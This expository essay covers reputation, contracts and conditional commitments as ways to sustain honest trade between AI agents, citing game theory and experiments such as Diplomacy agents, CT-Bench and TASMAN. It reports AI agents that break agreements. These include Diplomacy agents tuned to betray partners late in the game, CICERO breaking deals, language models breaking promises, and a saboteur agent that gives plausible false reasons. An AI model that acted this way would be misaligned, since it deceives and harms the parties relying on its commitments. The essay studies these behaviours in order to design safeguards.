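If both agents know which round is the last, honest trade should fail in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. People often don't behave as this argument predicts, and economists have tried to explain why. The game theorist Reinhard Selten posed the problem with a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a competitor costs the chain more than tolerating it. In Selten's model the chain never fights, though one would expect it to fight the early competitors to scare off the rest. It has no reason to fight the last one, so fighting the one before would not deter the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

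Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the chain's preferences changes the result. In their example, competitors think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the chain benefits from fighting. A chain that doesn't benefit would now fight early competitors, because giving in once would reveal its preferences. Knowing this, competitors stay out until only three markets remain. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored many of the same issues in a companion article, with more detailed models of the firms.

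The same reasoning can sustain honesty. Suppose a supplier will trade with 20 buyers in turn, each of which can see how the supplier treated the earlier ones. The buyers think there is a 10% chance that the supplier is an honest type that always delivers and a 90% chance that it is an opportunist that cares only about money. As before, a buyer pays only if it thinks delivery is at least 60% likely.

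An opportunist would cheat the last buyer, so that buyer pays only if it is at least 60% sure that the supplier is honest. The second-to-last buyer needs to be only 36% sure, because an opportunist might deliver to win the last buyer's payment. If the overall chance of delivery is then 60%, a delivery raises the last buyer's belief that the supplier is honest from 36% to 60% (0.36/0.6 = 0.6), which is enough for it to pay.

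With *n* trades left, a buyer pays only if it puts the chance that the supplier is honest at 0.6ⁿ or more, which is 7.8% when five trades are left. The buyers start at 10%, which is enough for all the early trades. An opportunist delivers to each of the first 15 buyers, because a single failure would expose it and end its sales. It may cheat any of the last five, and some of them refuse to pay. If the buyers start at only 1%, the supplier still delivers reliably until ten trades are left.

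However, the outcome depends heavily on what type of supplier buyers suspect they face. Fudenberg and Maskin found that in long games with a known end, a small doubt about the players' payoffs can support almost any outcome that repetition without a known end can. If buyers suspect that the supplier always insists on a price of 99, the result could be very different than if they suspect it is honest.

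### What other buyers need to know

A supplier with a bad reputation can lose business with buyers it has never met. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much cooperation this can support. In their model, strangers in a large population meet at random each period and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone can see what each name has done and with whom. If names are permanent and players stay for at least two periods on average, a simple rule is enough for full cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last period, and they defect against everyone else.

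Players can't apply this rule using only a count of betrayals. A player who betrays a cheat is carrying out the punishment, so others need to know what the cheat had done before. Likewise, a supplier that refused to ship to a buyer who hadn't paid would look dishonest in a list of undelivered orders.

Real records also depend on what people choose to report. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, apparently because they feared receiving them in return. After one transaction went wrong, a seller sent the buyer a check for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

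Reputation also works only if buyers are willing to punish suppliers with bad records. A buyer that expects to lose its 60 gives up nothing by refusing to pay. But if a supplier with a bad record offers to ship before payment, the buyer would gain by accepting, and each buyer that accepts weakens the penalty that protects everyone else.

### Agents that punish broken agreements

Punishment can hurt the punisher more when it involves more than refusing to deal. An early test with AI agents used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then move at the same time, and their agreements are not binding.

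In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took neural networks that could play Diplomacy without communicating and added a way to propose and accept agreements about the next turn. One protocol let two players agree only not to attack each other, while another let them agree on exact moves. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won more often than those that could not, by up to 56% with peace agreements and up to 2.49 times as often with agreements on exact moves.

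The researchers then introduced agents that could break agreements. The more sophisticated kind chose its best move assuming that its partner would keep the agreement. These agents won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against cheating. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them, which greatly reduced the advantage of cheating but did not always remove it. Others retaliated by choosing moves that both raised their own chance of winning and lowered the cheat's. When these retaliating agents were in the majority, they won more often than the cheats.

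A more patient cheating agent did slightly better. The researchers tuned it to keep its agreements until it could gain a lot from a breach and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept more than 99% of its agreements. In games where it broke an agreement, the first breach came around turn 82 of 101 with peace agreements and turn 93 of 110 with agreements on exact moves. It won 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents with peace agreements and 1.0% more often with agreements on exact moves. Sanctions therefore left little to gain from breaking agreements near the end of the game, but they did not eliminate the problem.

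Sanctioning agents retaliated with moves they could have used to win, so an agent that learned from experience might stop retaliating and leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not fully stable. Their agents carried no reputation between games, and the researchers suggested that repeated games with the same opponents could strengthen cooperation.

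Meta trained CICERO, a Diplomacy agent that communicates in ordinary language, to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of its games and found that it still broke deals. A message can match an agent's plan when sent and become false when the plan changes. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) made the full game playable by any language model and counted broken promises over eight games per model. The models most often broke promises to support another player or to join an attack.

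These results also bear on the example with 20 buyers, who need some reason to think a supplier might be honest. A developer's statement that it trained the agent to be honest is weak evidence.

### When a new name is cheap

Losing a good reputation is a penalty only if the supplier can't easily replace it. Suppose a new identity costs the supplier *c*, paid immediately after a breach, and buyers treat newcomers like established suppliers. A supplier that cheats can then either give up its future business, worth δV, or buy a new identity for *c*, so it loses at most the smaller of the two.

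At a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the future business is worth 80 to the supplier, more than the 40 it gains by cheating. But if it can return under a new name for 10, it loses only 10 by cheating, so it cheats. To keep it honest, cheating must cost it at least 30 more, through either a higher entry fee or a bond that it forfeits after a breach.

Buyers can also make newcomers accept worse terms, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. Online traders of playing cards did this by having the person without a reputation send their card first. In the parts trade, a new supplier could sell its first batch for 20 instead of 60. A supplier that cheats and returns under a new name would then pay 10 for the name and expect to lose another 32 on its first sale (the price cut of 40 times the 0.8 chance of another round). The total of 42 just exceeds the gain from cheating.

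This treatment is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers pay dues. In theory, everyone could welcome newcomers and agree to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but a single mistake or malicious player would then ruin the whole market. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the dues reduce the possible gains from cooperation by about 5%. Part of this loss arises because betraying a newcomer destroys value in their game, whereas a lower price for the first batch only transfers money, provided that new suppliers can afford it.

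Entry fees let traders trust newcomers immediately, but they keep some honest traders out. A supplier that expects to make only one sale, earning 20, would not pay a fee of 40 to enter. Friedman and Resnick add that a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest traders. If suppliers post a bond instead of paying a fee, honest ones get their money back when they leave, but someone needs the authority to decide when a supplier forfeits its bond.

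Their preferred solution is for an intermediary to give each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a particular marketplace, which the person cannot replace. Other traders distrust anyone without one. The intermediary does not need to know which identifier belongs to whom, because it can use a blind signature, a cryptographic technique for signing something without seeing it. This is like signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which holds the identifier. Other traders can then hold a trader to its record without learning who it is.

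### What stands behind an agent's name

Friedman and Resnick's scheme of once-in-a-lifetime identifiers relies on each participant being a single person who can prove who they are. A principal can run many copies of a software agent, and if each copy could claim its own identifier, the principal could replace a bad reputation by starting another copy. The identifier would need to belong to the principal, so that a breach by any of its agents counts against all of them.

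Copies also let an agent exploit a good reputation many times at once. Suppose a supplier agent usually fills one order per round, then accepts three in the same round from buyers who can't see one another's orders. If it keeps all three payments without delivering, it gains 120, while its future business is still worth only 80. A good record therefore protects a buyer only if the buyer also knows how much the supplier has promised to others. Copies could also pose as satisfied buyers and fill the record with false praise.

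A buyer agent that loses its memory when it restarts may buy again from a supplier that cheated it last week. The supplier then has no more reason to fear losing the buyer's business than if the buyer had never noticed the breach. The buyer's principal can prevent this by keeping the trading record outside the agent and giving it to the agent at the start of each session.

A principal can also keep a name while changing the agent behind it, by installing a new model or rewriting the instructions. Either change can greatly affect how the agent behaves. In Sajja and colleagues' tests, breach rates fell sharply when the prompt included an instruction not to break the contract first. A buyer could learn little from a hundred deliveries under that prompt about what the agent would do without it.

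After such a change, the principal still loses future business if its new agent cheats, so the record continues to deter it. But the record is no longer good evidence that the agent is honest. In the example with 20 buyers, a buyer that learned of the new model would have reason to discard much of the confidence built up by earlier deliveries, while one that didn't know would be too trusting. The same risk arises when somebody sells an established name, a practice that Friedman and Resnick mention in connection with work by the economist Steven Tadelis.

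### When agents recognise a bad partner

Even an accurate record is useful only if agents act on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tested this with a negotiation game called TASMAN. Five agents represent organisations that must agree on five issues in a project, such as its budget and location. Each issue has four options, so there are 1,024 possible deals. A deal passes if four of the five agents accept it. One agent secretly wants no deal, but has to give plausible reasons for its votes. Every game has at least seven deals that would satisfy all four honest agents.

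The same agents played 20 games in a row, each with up to 15 rounds of proposals and votes. After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, based on the public record of that game. Only these scores carried over to the next game.

The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores. In the first, the model judged the others by its own criteria. In the second, it used a fixed list of five measures, such as how often an agent's vote had blocked a deal. In the third, an older method called the beta reputation system, the model only counts good and bad actions, and a formula converts the counts into a score. In its simplest form, the score is (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), so an agent with three good actions and one bad one scores 0.67. TASMAN also gives less weight to older games.

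Sarker and colleagues tried four models, running two of them with and without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in more than 94% of games even without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. Models without extended reasoning often accepted deals worse than no deal. The researchers therefore focused on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, both with extended reasoning.

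Both models could identify the saboteur. In groups with two hard bargainers (honest agents that hold out for more than their minimum), the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Gemini did best with its own criteria and Grok with the fixed list. The formula was fairly reliable for both.

But knowing who the saboteur was did not reliably produce more deals. The table shows how often the agents reached agreement when they used their own criteria. In the last column, they also received advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

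| Model | Hard bargainers | No scores | Scores only | Scores and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini | 1 | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok | 2 | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok | 1 | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Scores alone did not produce a statistically significant improvement under any scoring method. Advice helped Grok much more than Gemini. To find out why, the researchers gave Grok agents the advice together with scores that other Grok agents had formed without it. In groups with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method. The agents without advice had therefore formed useful scores but had not used them well. Agents given the advice with random scores showed no significant improvement over agents with no scores, so the advice did not help by itself.

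The agents did use trust in one way, accepting only 15% to 28% of the saboteur's proposals, compared with 48% to 60% of those from honest agents. But they rejected too many good proposals. A deal could pass if only the saboteur voted against it, but a second vote against it would block it. In groups with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores included an honest proposal, acceptable to every honest agent, that failed because one hard bargainer voted with the saboteur. For Grok the share was up to 48%. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it realised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the result. Some agents assumed that a deal was already lost because the saboteur would reject it, and others were waiting for a better offer.

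The design may have contributed to this. When voting, an agent saw its trust score for the proposer but not for the other voters. If an honest agent made the proposal, the voter did not see the saboteur's low score. An agent that saw all the scores might have found it easier to count the votes.

TASMAN also leaves open whether a reputation would deter cheating. The saboteur always wanted the negotiations to fail, so a low trust score could not change its behaviour. A supplier that wants to keep selling has more to lose, provided buyers refuse to pay suppliers with bad records and still buy from those they have reason to trust.

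## Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract can deter a supplier from breaching even in a single trade by requiring it to pay if it does, whereas reputation deters it only through the business it might lose later.

A formal contract is a rule, accepted by all parties, that transfers payoff between them depending on what they do. Suppose the buyer and supplier agents meet only once and agree that if the supplier takes the 60 without delivering, it must pay the buyer 60.

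| What happens | Buyer, no contract | Supplier, no contract | Buyer, with contract | Supplier, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, supplier delivers | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Buyer pays, supplier keeps the money | −60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The supplier now earns 20 by delivering and nothing by keeping the money, so it delivers. The buyer can predict this, so it pays.

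Any payment above 40, the gain from breach, would give the supplier a reason to deliver. The exact size matters if the supplier fails to deliver anyway, perhaps by mistake. The buyer would then lose 10 with a payment of 50, break even with 60, and gain the 40 it expected with 100. Above 100, the buyer would prefer the delivery to fail and might turn the truck away. This assumes that the supplier cannot avoid paying, for example by emptying its account.

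### From proposal to transfer

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, developed a general procedure for contracts between AI agents. They published a journal version with Mehul Damani in 2024. The procedure has four steps:

1. One agent proposes a contract.
2. The other agents accept or refuse it. A single refusal cancels the contract, and the agents then play the original game. If everyone accepts, the contract can require a signing payment straight away.
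3. The agents play, and each can still choose any action. The supplier remains free to keep the money.
4. Payments follow automatically from what the agents did. Whatever one agent pays, others receive, so the contract adds nothing to the total.

A contract θ specifies a payment θᵢ(s, a) to each agent *i* for every situation *s* and combination of actions *a*, and the payments add up to zero. The contract changes agent *i*'s payoff from Rᵢ(s, a) to Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a). In the refund contract, θ is +60 for the buyer and −60 for the supplier if the supplier keeps the money, and zero otherwise.

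An agent cannot break a contract that changes the payoffs, but it can choose an action that costs it money. By contrast, agents paid no penalty for ignoring the terms of the catering contracts that Sajja and colleagues tested.

### Why a selfish proposer chooses the best total

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with contracts is jointly optimal, meaning that selfish agents reach the outcome with the largest total payoff. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as a supplier's threat to withhold delivery when a contract would make that unprofitable.

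The proof depends on how much the proposer can keep. Suppose the buyer makes the proposal. The supplier gets 0 without a contract, so it refuses any contract that would leave it with less. Since the surplus is 60, the buyer can get at most 60. It can get all 60 by combining the refund clause with a signing payment of 20 from the supplier, which takes the supplier's whole profit.

The supplier then gains nothing by accepting, but in equilibrium it accepts anyway. If it refused, the buyer could get it to accept by leaving it one cent of profit, or half a cent, or any smaller positive amount. The buyer would have no best offer, because it could always offer slightly less, and an equilibrium requires a best offer.

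In general, the proposer can get the largest possible total payoff minus what the others would receive without a contract. It cannot change that amount, so it does best by making the total as large as possible.

The proposer also keeps the entire gain. If the supplier made the proposal, it could ask for a signing payment of 40 and earn 60, leaving the buyer with nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues note that this does not matter for some uses, such as coordinating a fleet of robots, but is clearly unfair in others. Designers could limit the payments, though this might reduce the total payoff.

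The theorem requires that everyone can see the state of the game and that the contract can identify who departed from the plan. A refund clause, for example, does little about defects that nobody can trace to the supplier. The contract must also be able to impose penalties as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game.

A further condition is that only one agent makes proposals. If several agents can make them, one may try to improve its bargaining position before another's turn. For example, a supplier that expects the buyer to make the next offer might spend money courting a second customer it doesn't need, so that the buyer has to offer more. The money spent this way reduces the agents' combined payoff.

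Another problem in larger groups is that an agent may be able to stay out of a contract and still benefit when the rest sign it. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, found that voluntary negotiations lead to efficient outcomes with two parties but can fail with more. If ten suppliers would benefit from a new access road, each would prefer the other nine to sign the contract that pays for it. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' procedure, one refusal cancels the contract for everyone, so no supplier can refuse to sign and still get the road.

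### Whether learning agents find good contracts

The theorem concerns agents that play perfectly. Christoffersen and colleagues also tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to increase a reward. Groups of two, four and eight agents played five games. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, and clearing it earns nothing. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while the cars ahead of it lose only 1.

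The researchers designed a contract for each game and left one number for the agents to agree on. In Cleanup, that number was the payment for each piece of waste removed. In Emergency Merge, it was the rate at which the ambulance paid cars for staying behind it.

Agents with contracts usually earned far more in total than agents trained separately, even when those agents could give each other gifts. In most versions of the three more complex games, agents with contracts did at least as well as a single controller that chose every agent's action. The exception was the two-agent version of Harvest, another apple-gathering game. The two agents had so much room that they rarely got in each other's way, and agents without contracts did best.

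Standard training performed poorly in some of the harder games, including Cleanup with four or eight agents. The researchers think this happened because the agents had not yet learned how to respond to a contract, so the proposer could not tell which contracts were good. Their solution, MOCA, splits training into two phases. The agents first play under random contracts until they have learned how to act under each, then learn which contracts to propose and accept.

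The catering agents may have had the same difficulty in choosing clauses.

### Promises that nobody has to accept

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that promises of payment can cause problems when they don't require acceptance by all parties, even though acceptance may seem a formality because nobody would refuse money. In the paper's model, each player publicly announces what it will pay the others for each combination of actions. These promises are enforceable and bind the player who makes them without anyone else's consent.

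One of their examples has two players who each decide whether to contribute to a shared project. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both get 0 when they could have had 2.

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. A player that stopped contributing would save 2 but lose the other's payment of 2, so neither has a reason to stop, and the dilemma seems to be solved.

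However, A can do better by changing its promise. B is still offering 2 for A's contribution, but A now promises B 1.10 for every contribution that either of them makes. The payoffs become:

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| A does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A's promise to pay B if A contributes cancels more than half of the 2 that B offered, so A now does better by not contributing, whatever B does. B still contributes, because 0.1 is better than nothing. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, while their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.

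B could do the same. Jackson and Wilkie calculated that a player who alone could make promises would be able to get almost 3 in this game. They proved that players will settle on a definite set of promises and actions only if each gets at least that much. Both players can't get that much here, because the total is never more than 4. In equilibrium, they choose their promises at random and the outcome is inefficient. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, the players can reach the best total in equilibrium without promises, but that outcome is no longer an equilibrium once they can make one-sided promises.

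If A needed B's acceptance, both payments would be part of one contract and neither would apply if B refused, so A could not collect B's 2 while cancelling its effect. A could still propose the lopsided arrangement, and B would accept 0.1 because the alternative is 0. But A would do better to propose that both contribute, with a fine for anyone who doesn't and a signing payment of almost 2 from B, which would give A almost the whole total of 4. The need for acceptance therefore gives A a reason to seek the largest total but does not protect B's share.

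*Alternate contracts for side payments* concludes that a certain kind of efficient outcome survives more often if two players take turns making promises than if they make them at the same time.

In the parts trade, a one-sided promise is enough. Only the supplier is tempted to cheat after the buyer has paid, so the buyer can safely pay if the supplier binds itself to a refund. Commitment is harder when both sides act at once and each can gain by manipulating the other.

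### Committing to actions instead of payments

Contracts with payments work only if the agents can pay one another, which is not always practical. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, had agents commit to actions instead. Each step of their game has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. After seeing all the proposals, each agent decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
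3. If everyone commits, the agents must carry out their proposals. If anyone declines, they all choose freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both agents propose to cooperate and both commit, neither can betray the other. Zhu and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and both agents prefer it to mutual betrayal. But mutual betrayal is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by committing if it expects the other to decline. The agents therefore have to learn to reach the cooperative equilibrium.

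Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit and what to do if there is no agreement. It estimates its long-run return from each combination of actions and gradually adjusts its choices to increase that return. It also considers how a different proposal would affect the other agents' willingness to commit, using either their actual decision rules or its own estimates of them. Many learning methods instead treat the other agents as part of the environment. Some versions also add a penalty during training for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement.

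In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation almost every time. Without an agreement, they almost never cooperated, so the training had not made them generally cooperative. They also learned to accept plans in which they would betray a cooperating partner, but they refused to commit to cooperating if the partner proposed betrayal.

Zhu and colleagues tested MOCA on the same game, and its agents ended up betraying each other. MOCA had solved the Prisoner's Dilemma in Christoffersen and colleagues' tests, but they had given it a contract that fined betrayal and left only the size of the fine open. Zhu and colleagues attribute MOCA's failure in their test to the lack of such a hand-designed contract. Its earlier success may therefore have depended on people choosing the right kind of contract beforehand.

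Some useful deals require a commitment that covers more than one step. In another of Zhu and colleagues' games, two agents each choose whether to insist or give way. If one insists and the other gives way, the first gains 2 and the second loses 1. Otherwise both get 0. No plan for a single step benefits both agents, but if they take turns, each gains 2 in one step and loses 1 in the next, an average gain of 0.5 per step. The agents learned to alternate when they could commit to several steps at once.

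The parts trade also needs a commitment that covers more than one step, because the buyer pays before the supplier delivers. If the agents could commit only to the first step, the buyer would be bound to pay but the supplier would not be bound to deliver.

Without payments, agents will commit only to plans that benefit each of them directly. Suppose the buyer needs a batch urgently, which adds 50 to the batch's value to the buyer and 30 to the supplier's costs. The surplus would rise from 60 to 80, but at the usual price the supplier would lose 10, so it would not commit. Christoffersen and colleagues make the same objection to action commitments, using the example of Cleanup, where no agent would agree to clean the river without being paid.

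### Contracts that language models negotiate

Researchers have also tested contracts with agents that negotiate in ordinary language. Yocum and colleagues (2023) extended formal contracts to Minecraft, and Yan and colleagues (2024) ran another early test. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* introduces CT-Bench, a test in which language models write their own contract terms.

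Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Half of the squares in between are red and half are blue. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and otherwise gets nothing. The researchers told the models to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit.

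The test uses 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can finish alone. On another 20, which the researchers call mutually dependent, each player needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version, players make "pay for partner" agreements instead of swapping chips directly. Each player promises to pay for some of the other's later moves, but can refuse when the time comes. Players broke an average of 32% of these promises, though this includes cases in which they had run out of the right chips.

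The researchers then let the players negotiate one contract before their first move, with up to eight turns to agree. They tested three types:

- In a coded trading contract, the players agree which squares each will pay for. Another language model turns the agreement into a structured list, which both players must approve. The game then transfers the chips automatically. A player that cannot supply a promised chip scores 0.
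- In a natural-language contract, the players make the same kind of agreement, but there is no list. The other model acts as a judge. It rereads the negotiation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- In a points contract, each player promises up to 20 points to the other if it reaches the goal itself. The game transfers the points at the end.

The points contract is closest to Christoffersen and colleagues' formal contracts because it changes the payoffs but doesn't restrict the players' actions. The two trading contracts are closer to Zhu and colleagues' commitments to actions.

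### Why code did better than language

The table shows how coded trading contracts affect joint reward, the players' combined score as a share of the maximum of 140.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Joint reward, no contract | Joint reward, coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
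| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Average | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Nearly all the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had the lowest scores without contracts. The breach rate alone does not explain which models benefited, because Llama Scout broke more than half its promises but did no better with a coded contract.

In a second version of the game, players exchanged chips on the spot, so neither had to rely on a promise. Coded contracts then raised the average joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. The larger gain in the main version suggests that the contracts helped mostly by making promises reliable.

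Natural-language contracts did not improve the average, which was 0.75. On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and 46% with a natural-language one.

The natural-language contracts do not seem to have had worse terms than the coded ones. Both kinds covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed per game, so the players still had to make further agreements. They proposed an average of 3.0 "pay for partner" deals per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language contracts. When models declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time with natural language and 74% with code. The paper concludes that the models relied too heavily on natural-language contracts and stopped looking for the other trades they needed.

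The contract's format may have contributed to this. A player with a coded contract could check a short list for missing squares. With a natural-language contract, it had only the conversation, which might have covered many squares the players never agreed on.

The judge's mistakes are a less likely explanation. The researchers found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved as part of a contract, but this check could not reveal moves the judge should have approved but didn't.

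### When payments do not change behaviour

Points contracts also made little difference. The average joint reward was 0.78, and the average breach rate fell only from 32% to 30%. In theory, the contracts should have given players a reason to keep their promises. A player who uses a chip on the other player's move loses 5 points, so a promise of 10 points if the other player finishes would more than make up for the loss.

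The main results come from models playing against copies of themselves. A smaller experiment on the mutually dependent boards paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B, which had broken almost all its promises to its own copy. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 scored an average of 0.0 as Red and 3.2 as Blue. Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises as Red and none of its 31 as Blue.

A points contract left GPT-4.1's scores almost unchanged, at 0.1 and 3.9. A coded trading contract raised them to 54.0 and 48.5, probably because a payment helps only if the other agent considers it when choosing its action. Once Qwen had signed the coded contract, the game transferred the chips, so Qwen had no such choice to make.

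Coded contracts were less useful with a reliable partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to GPT-4.1 even without a contract. With a coded contract, GPT-4.1's average score against Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from about 70 to about 60.

These results may not hold for the agents that firms use now. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might respond better to payments or write more complete contracts. Most models played each board only once under each set of rules, but the contract types kept the same ranking when the researchers ran GPT-4.1 five times per board. The players made only one contract per game and did not meet again, so the experiment does not show whether they would learn to write better contracts.

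### Who gained on unequal boards

On the boards where only Blue needed help, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Red had the stronger position and could have demanded more in return, but 49% of these contracts covered the same number of squares for each player. The researchers suggest that a better deal would have required Red to plan the contract and a new route together, and that the models defaulted to balanced terms because this was too hard.

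Points contracts were simpler to bargain over, but their terms were much less equal. On 39% of the unequal boards, and 74% for the Qwen models, only one player was due to receive any points. In one game between two GPT-4.1 agents, Red asked Blue for 20 points in return for its help and offered Blue no points. Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. Blue could still gain from the deal, because it would have scored nothing without Red's help.

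Red also made the first proposal in every negotiation. With points contracts, it secured about 60% of the promised points even on boards where it had no other advantage. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the proposer gets the whole gain, but the other side can only accept or refuse, whereas Blue could make counteroffers in CT-Bench.

Red's share also depended on what it knew about Blue. The researchers ran further negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which they either showed or hid each player's position, chips and best route. On the unequal boards, the points contracts promised Red an average of 12.9 more points than Blue when this information was visible, and 5.1 more when it was hidden. Similarly, a buyer agent with no other source of parts could expect to pay more if the supplier knew that it had no alternative.

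## Conditional commitments: readable programs and mediators

Two agents can also make cooperation safe without payments, if each commits to cooperate only when the other is committed too. Most research on this idea uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the following payoffs (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without commitments, both defect and get 1.

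### Why the obvious pledge is circular

A pledge to do whatever the other player does works when only one player makes it. If both players make it, the pledges hold whether both cooperate or both defect, so they don't determine what happens. Other pairs of pledges can't both be kept, such as when A pledges to do the same as B and B pledges to do the opposite of A.

Software has the same problem. Two programs that each wait for the other's decision will wait forever. A conditional commitment works only if a player or program can check its condition without already knowing the outcome.

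### Programs that compare their texts

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of the game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player that submits anything else faces a program that defects, so it gets at most 1. The program only compares the two texts, so it avoids the circular problem of two programs each having to predict what the other will do.

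The buyer and the supplier in the parts trade have different jobs, so their shared program would have to cover both. It could pay when buying and deliver when selling, as long as the other side's program had the same text.

This equilibrium is fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if somebody from a different community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions defect against each other. An extra comment in the code is enough to cause this. Two firms could agree on the exact text, but if one later fixed a typo, cooperation would stop until the other made the same change.

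### Programs that look for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, not how it is written. Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and four colleagues developed one approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

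Two FairBots seem to bring back the circularity, since each must find a proof about a program that is itself searching for a proof. Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, resolves this. Under the theorem, if a formal system can reason about its own proofs and can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of P, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This argument can be carried out within the proof system, so the system can prove that P is true if there is a proof of P. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so its search limit must be high enough to reach the proof.

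As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing FairBot therefore cannot get more than 2, and can do no better than submit FairBot too.

### Programs that run each other

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. It has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without checking anything.
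2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy what it does.

When two copies play, A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of cooperating immediately without running the other program, so the chain ends after an average of 1/ε runs. Every earlier program in the chain copies the move of the program it ran, so the two copies always cooperate.

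Because of the first step, the ε-grounded program does worse against a program that always defects than it would by defecting itself. It gets 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, it averages 0.95, which is 0.05 less than it would get by defecting. The program that always defects averages 3 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.10, still much less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

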